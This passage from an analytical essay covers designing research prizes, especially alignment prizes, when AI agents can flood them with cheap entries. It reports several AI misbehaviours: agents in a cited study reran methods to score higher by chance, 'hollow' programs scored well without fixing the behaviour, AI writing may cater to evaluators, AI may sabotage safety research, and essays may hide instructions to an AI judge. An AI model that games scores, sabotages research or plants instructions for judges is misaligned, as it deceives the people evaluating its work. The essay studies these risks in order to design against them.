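The theorem assumes the organiser can see entrants' ability beforehand. An organiser who misjudges it may exclude the strongest entrant from the final. Liu and colleagues tested the design with imperfect information and found that a contest between two finalists still did better than an open one, but the organiser's estimates in their test had a correlation of about 0.83 with true ability. That accuracy may be realistic on a platform where entrants have long records, but not for newcomers or for proposals that AI has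 polished.

The model also assumes that doing twice as much is twice as burdensome, that many people enter and that the judges always recognise the best performance. It treats quality as depending only on ability and effort, which leaves out the chance that a less able entrant has the better idea. This is a serious omission for research prizes, where a sponsor may value several independent attempts. If entrants finish their work before the organiser chooses finalists, as in most prizes, the shortlist saves judging time but can't make finalists work harder.

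Other models lead to different results. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the organiser doesn't announce the cut-off. Two finalists were again best for top performance, but the advantage grew with the size of the field instead of settling at 4/3. In a similar setting, *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that everyone works hardest when the organiser admits all players. According to the 2026 paper, both kinds of model often can't guarantee a stable outcome, which is a reason to give them less weight. Still, the advice to invite only two finalists depends on details that an organiser can't easily check.

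Inviting a few more finalists is worthwhile if the organiser doubts that it can identify the two strongest entrants. The loss is fairly small, since going from two finalists to five lowers the best performance in the model by about a sixth.

### Buying more judging time

Organisers can also pay for more reading. At $100 an hour, reading 5,000 entries for two hours each would cost $1 million, which is too much for a $100,000 prize. With $100,000 for judging, the organisers could pay for a six-minute look at every entry and full readings of 250.

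A sponsor with a fixed budget can set aside a share for judging. This increases the time available per entry in two ways, because it pays for more judging and the smaller purse attracts fewer entries. Suppose the sponsor has $150,000 and an entry costs $10 to produce. The table uses the earlier ceiling on entries, the purse divided by the cost of one entry.

| Purse | Judging budget | Most entries worth sending | Judging time per entry |
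|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| $75,000 | $75,000 | 7,500 | 6 minutes |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 5,000 | 12 minutes |

Halving the purse quadruples the time per entry, but a smaller purse attracts fewer serious entrants. The sponsor should set the share before the call opens, since a promised purse is hard to reduce.

Paying entrants to judge works only in some contests. Yield Giving paid $500 to each applicant that completed its reviews, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Four Big Takeaways from MacKenzie Scott's Open Call Grant Drop* (2024). Even if every applicant had qualified, this would have cost $3.2 million, or 0.5% of the $640 million in grants. Inside Philanthropy's *A Look Under the Hood of MacKenzie Scott's Yield Giving Open Call* reports that reviewing was supposed to take two and a half hours, so the pay came to about $200 an hour. In a prize open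 to anyone, a payment like that would make worthless entries profitable, because an AI agent could enter just to collect it. Such a prize would do better to hire outside judges, or to pay only entrants who reach a late round.

Rolling deadlines spread out the judges' work. Someone who can't spare 40 hours in one month may be able to give four hours a month for ten months. The organiser also learns early what share of entries are valid and can change the rules for later rounds. But rejected entrants can try again, so the organiser should limit resubmissions. If the prize is for the best entry, the organiser also has to hold the money until the last round or divide it among the rounds.

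Closing a prize to new entries once it reaches capacity guarantees that judges can read everything they accept, but it rewards speed. One person with AI agents could fill a prize with room for 200 entries within hours of opening, while a careful researcher is still working. Limiting the number of registered entrants is fairer than limiting the number of finished entries. People register before they start, the organiser checks their identity and draws lots if there are too many, and everyone with a place gets the same deadline. Some will never submit, so the organiser can offer more places than the judges have room for, or take a deposit and return it when the entry arrives.

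A bounty program does less harm by capping new reports each week, and exempting those with a working proof of concept, than by closing for a long time, because a reporter who is turned away one week can try again the next.

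## A worked design for an alignment research prize

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, even if those systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Some of this work is experimental, such as training a chatbot to lie less often, and some is mathematical or philosophical, such as working out what would make a very capable agent accept being switched off.

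### Earlier alignment prizes

The AI Alignment Prize opened in November 2017 with $5,000 in prize money. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for novel ideas and said they would judge them subjectively. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who funded the prize, had the final say. People could send many ideas but win only once. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported over 40 entries in two months. They chose six winners and tripled the prize money.

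The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced the prize. LessWrong also lists the organisers' time as one bottleneck, even at that volume. The organisers ended the prize after the fourth round because participation was falling. In the discussion under *AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one organiser said that ten times the money might bring growth but would mostly attract bad entries.

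The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, received more entries when it asked in early 2022 for ways to make an AI model answer honestly about what it knows. From 197 proposals, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the center promised to summarise the proposals and give counterexamples, which are cases where a proposal would fail. Judges can reject entries faster when a contest asks for something that a single counterexample can refute, though someone still has to find the counterexample.

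The AI Alignment Awards asked for 500 words on one of two open problems. In 2023 they received 118 submissions and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Students and other junior researchers could screen entries before senior researchers judged them. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal would help, and a quarter each for understanding the problem and for stating the proposal's limitations. AI can now write convincing answers on all three criteria. A judge wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal "isn't particularly promising" but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. That was a good reason to reward a promising newcomer, but today an AI might have supplied that understanding.

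In comments on the announcement, two researchers said that subjective criteria, large sums and judges from a small community would look suspicious to outsiders. The organisers replied that they would prefer precise criteria, but that nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to write such criteria.

ALTER, another non-profit, offered $50,000 for a contribution to one mathematical approach to alignment, and required specific kinds of mathematical result. One person would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. If no finalist scored at least 12 out of 16, ALTER would not award the main prize. Such a minimum keeps a sponsor from having to reward the best of a poor field. The weak point is the first step, where one person could reject the best entry without anyone else seeing it.

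None of these prizes faced a flood of AI entries. Even in 2024, AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reported 90 entries, only one of which was obviously the work of an AI.

### The case for a very large prize

In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined the idea of a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more for solving an important alignment problem. The analysis, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, took about 16 hours, and its author called it very preliminary. The author was mildly excited about the idea, but only if an organiser could run the prize especially well.

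The main requirement was a question that entrants could clearly show they had solved. Outside researchers are unlikely to spend months on a problem if the only test is whether five alignment researchers like the answer. The author therefore favoured engineering problems over theory, and suggested launching the prize only after nearly all alignment researchers had accepted the question and a sceptic had tried to find fault with it. The main obstacle was finding such a question.

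In the middle scenario, the prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, roughly 5% of all the hours people had spent on AI safety by then. If $100 million were enough to attract that much research, each hour would cost about $570.

The analysis treated the cost of reviewing entries as negligible next to a purse of up to $1 billion, which was reasonable in 2022. But if an entry costs $10 to produce, the earlier ceiling on the number of entries, purse divided by entry cost, is 100 million. A prize that size would need a question whose answers a machine can check, at least in the first round.

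### Which alignment work judges can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In what he calls normal science, judges also have to decide whether an experiment was useful and how to interpret it, but they can check an interpretation with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue about the work, because no later result will show who was right.

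Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds, because people have a good record of evaluating science. Disagreements last much longer in conceptual fields. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Measuring deception in a model belongs to the first two, while proposing an overall safety strategy or identifying a new threat is often conceptual.

Judging conceptual work is especially hard in alignment because experts disagree about which existing research is any good, so the verdict depends on which experts the organiser picks. AI authorship adds another difficulty. Judges who know a human researcher usually have some reason to think that person is trying to do good work, but an AI may have learned to produce whatever evaluators like. Carlsmith also considers the possibility of a future system sabotaging safety research.

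Some people object that the testable work is irrelevant because experiments on today's models reveal little about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which might seize control before anyone could study it. They also argue that making one safe requires a very deep understanding of minds and values. Carlsmith replies that deep theories are often testable. Einstein's relativity, for instance, was a conceptual advance that made predictions. He also thinks the first goal should be an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, which may not need much untestable theory. He still expects a safe superintelligence to require some conceptual work, so a prize that rewards only measurable results would leave out important work.

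Purely theoretical ideas can also become testable. Carlsmith notes that this has happened with ideas about deceptive AI. An organiser could therefore hold back part of a conceptual award until someone can test the work's predictions.

### Ten failures with a score

The most favourable evidence comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on a small open model in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

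The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public tests. On each test, a method's result was the share of the possible improvement it achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method got zero if there was even one test it failed to improve. A separate evaluator ran the tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. It also kept one more test hidden from the agents. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, and another AI checked whether the code matched the paper.

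The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so the real gap is probably smaller.

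An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, or about $6 per method, not counting computing costs. Anyone could enter a prize for this kind of work at a similar cost.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to score higher by chance, and a prize entrant would do the same if the rules allowed it.

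The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because, with so few test questions, the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The tests may also miss failures that appear only after days of independent work, and nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training. This approach can't address failures that have no test.

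### Essays that only people can judge

Philosophy is closer to the hard end of alignment research. Goodsell and Thornley's AI Philosophy Competition let each entrant submit up to three essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. At least a dozen philosophers, including David Chalmers, are judging the essays. The top prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026 and the results are due at the end of January, so it is too early to say how well the judging works.

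Every entry also needed a human custodian who gave a real name and email address. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) describes a message from an AI agent that said it had finished an essay but could find nobody to submit it. He wasn't sure whether the message was a joke. If it was genuine, the rule tied each entry to a person, as a quota requires.

In 2027, the Marc Sanders Foundation will run its usual philosophy of mind prize alongside a one-time prize that permits AI help (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Entrants to the second prize must remove anything that reveals whether they used AI, or which model. This lets judges consider the essay alone, but the foundation relies on authors to choose the right prize.

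### A $1 million budget with two tracks

Suppose a sponsor has $1 million, expects 5,000 entries and can recruit experts for 600 hours of work. These figures are illustrative, and an organiser should replace them with their own. One track rewards programs that reduce a measured failure, and the other rewards essays that experts judge by opinion. Because nobody has measured how much deposits and quotas reduce a flood of entries, the plan assumes that 5,000 arrive even with both in force.

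| | Checkable track | Opinion track |
|---|---|---|
| Entries expected | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Good entries among them | 40 | 20 |
| Prizes | Ten of $40,000, one per failure | Ten of $30,000 |
| Each entry contains | A training program and a one-page description | Up to 3,000 words, a short summary, and a test that could disprove each main claim |
| Deposit | $20 | $50 |
| Quota | Two per person | One per person |
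| AI triage | Flags suspicious code but rejects nothing | Rejects only for listed faults |
| Audit of rejects | Rerun 400 programs | Experts look at half of the AI's rejects |
| Final reading | 80 programs, 45 minutes each | 100 essays, two hours each, then two more readings of the best 15 |

**The checkable track.** Before opening the call, the organiser should run AI agents on each failure, as Chen and colleagues did, and publish the best result as the score to beat. Otherwise the sponsor might pay $40,000 for a method it could have found for a couple of thousand dollars.

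The organiser runs each program twice, with different random settings and test questions. Suppose 2 of the 40 good programs fail to run. If the other 38 truly score three standard errors above the worthless ones, keeping the top 200 after a single run would lose about five of them. The second run costs $16,000 and cuts that loss to less than one. The organiser then runs each of the 200 four times on a second hidden test and sends the best 80 to the experts.

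The experts check for hollow programs, which score well without fixing the underlying behaviour, for example by making the model refuse every difficult question. The budget assumes 40 of these. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers needed over 40 minutes per software patch, so 45 minutes per program is plausible but tight.

Entrants can first try their program on the organiser's system, and they forfeit the $20 if their entry still doesn't run or if it copies someone else's. The quota matters more, because it stops people from sending 100 versions and hoping for a lucky score.

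In the opinion track, an AI judge rejects about 200 essays for faults a person can verify, such as invented references, missing parts, near copies or hidden instructions to the judge. The budget assumes that it wrongly rejects one of the 20 good essays, close to the rate in Georgantas's test when only a small share of entries was rejected. Rejecting 560 essays would save another 72 hours but would lose about five good essays, based on the same test's rate for a cut that large.

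Two experts then spend six minutes each on every remaining essay, and the best 100 get a full reading. Suppose a good essay is in the top 2% for true quality, and each judgment is as noisy as a NeurIPS review in Arbuzov and colleagues' model. A good essay then has about a two in three chance of reaching the top 100. After also accounting for the AI's mistake, about 13 of the 20 good essays get a full reading. If the quick judgments have twice the error variance of a full review, only about 10 do. Even in the better case, roughly half of the ten awards would go to essays outside the true top 2%.

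The deposit does little to deter competent AI essays. An essay of average quality is worth only a few dollars to its sender because it is so unlikely to win. But an essay one standard deviation above average might have a 1 in 200 chance of winning $30,000, an expected value of $150, and its sender would get the deposit back. Only the quota and the identity checks limit the number of such essays.

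The experts' time divides as follows.

| Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Checking the tests and the AI judge before opening | 40 |
| Reading 80 programs | 60 |
| Two quick looks at each of 800 essays | 160 |
| Full readings of 100 essays | 200 |
| Two more readings of the best 15 essays | 60 |
| Looking at 100 essays the AI rejected | 10 |
| Appeals | 15 |
| Reserve | 55 |
| **Total** | **600** |

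The essays are a fifth of the entries but take 430 of these hours. The money goes mostly to prizes.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prizes | $700,000 |
| Building the tests and running the organiser's own agents | $100,000 |
| 600 expert hours at $150 | $90,000 |
| 9,600 program runs at $4 | $38,400 |
| Identity checks on 3,500 people at $3 | $10,500 |
| AI triage at $2 per entry | $10,000 |
| Staff, legal advice and payments | $51,100 |
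| **Total** | **$1,000,000** |

Judging an essay costs about $67 on average, compared with $14 for a program, not counting the cost of building the tests. The organiser returns most of the deposits, so they don't count as income.

### Ten times more entries, or ten times fewer

In the table, the 500-entry prize has a tenth as many good entries. The 50,000-entry prize has no more good entries than before, because the additional entries are worthless programs and average essays.

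| Total entries | Quick looks at essays | Cost of first program runs | Good programs lost before expert reading | Good essays lost before full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Not needed | $3,200 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 5,000 | 160 hours | $32,000 | 2 of 40 | 7 of 20 |
| 50,000 | 1,600 hours | $320,000 | 4 of 40 | 18 of 20 |

With 500 entries, the experts can read all 100 essays in full, so the organiser can do without AI triage on that track.

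As the volume rises, the experts first run out of time for the quick looks at essays. The reserve of 55 hours covers about 340 more essays, so the plan fails once essays exceed the forecast by roughly a third. At ten times the volume, the experts could take one quick look at about a quarter of the essays that passed the AI check, and only about two of the 20 good ones would get a full reading.

The organiser could hire 40 graduate students to do the quick looks for 40 hours each. At $50 an hour this would cost $80,000, which the sponsor can afford by trimming the prizes. But even if students judge as well as experts, only about eight good essays would reach a full reading, because more of the high scores would go by luck to some of the thousands of average essays. Limiting the track to 1,000 people chosen at random would protect the judges' time but exclude nine out of ten good authors.

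The checkable track mainly runs short of money. Program runs, AI triage and identity checks would cost about $470,000 more, leaving less than $230,000 for prizes. A $10 entry fee on each program would cover its first two runs and AI check. The more serious danger is a rise in the number of hollow programs. If there were 400 instead of 40, experts would need about 330 hours to read all the high scorers. More computing wouldn't solve that unless the organiser also wrote better tests.

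### When to invite entries or give grants

A sponsor could instead spend the opinion track's $300,000 on paying 20 researchers $15,000 each to write an essay. Three experts could read every essay in full in 120 hours, compared with 430 hours for the open track. But the sponsor would lose the chance to discover someone unknown, which was a main purpose of the AI Alignment Awards.

The AI Alignment Prize suggests that this loss may be smaller than it sounds. In the discussion under *AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one commenter said that all 16 awards seemed to have gone to people who already worked on alignment full-time or had the financial support to do so. One winner replied that he had developed his idea in his spare time, so the prize reached at least one person whom an organiser might not have invited. Another winner said she would probably not have written her essay, or would have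 written it much later, without the prize.

Grants suit work that takes months or needs expensive equipment, since few people can afford to do it for a small chance of a prize. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point about salaries, which pay for sustained work, while a prize may attract only a few hours of attention. The UK's AI Security Institute says it is funding 60 alignment projects with grants. Grant applications are also easy to write with AI, so a funder still needs a way to limit them, but it can consider an applicant's past work and stop paying if a project goes badly.

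A sponsor who wants to keep an open call can require every essay to come with a program that machines can score. ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles, requires each paper entered for its 2026 paper awards to be linked to a code submission that demonstrates its approach, though the code need not score well (*Paper Prize*). The 2025 contest received 15,154 entries for machine scoring but only 90 papers, according to ARC Prize. Reading 90 papers three times each, at two hours per reading, would take judges 540 hours. The requirement would exclude purely conceptual work, so a sponsor who wants that too should commission it.
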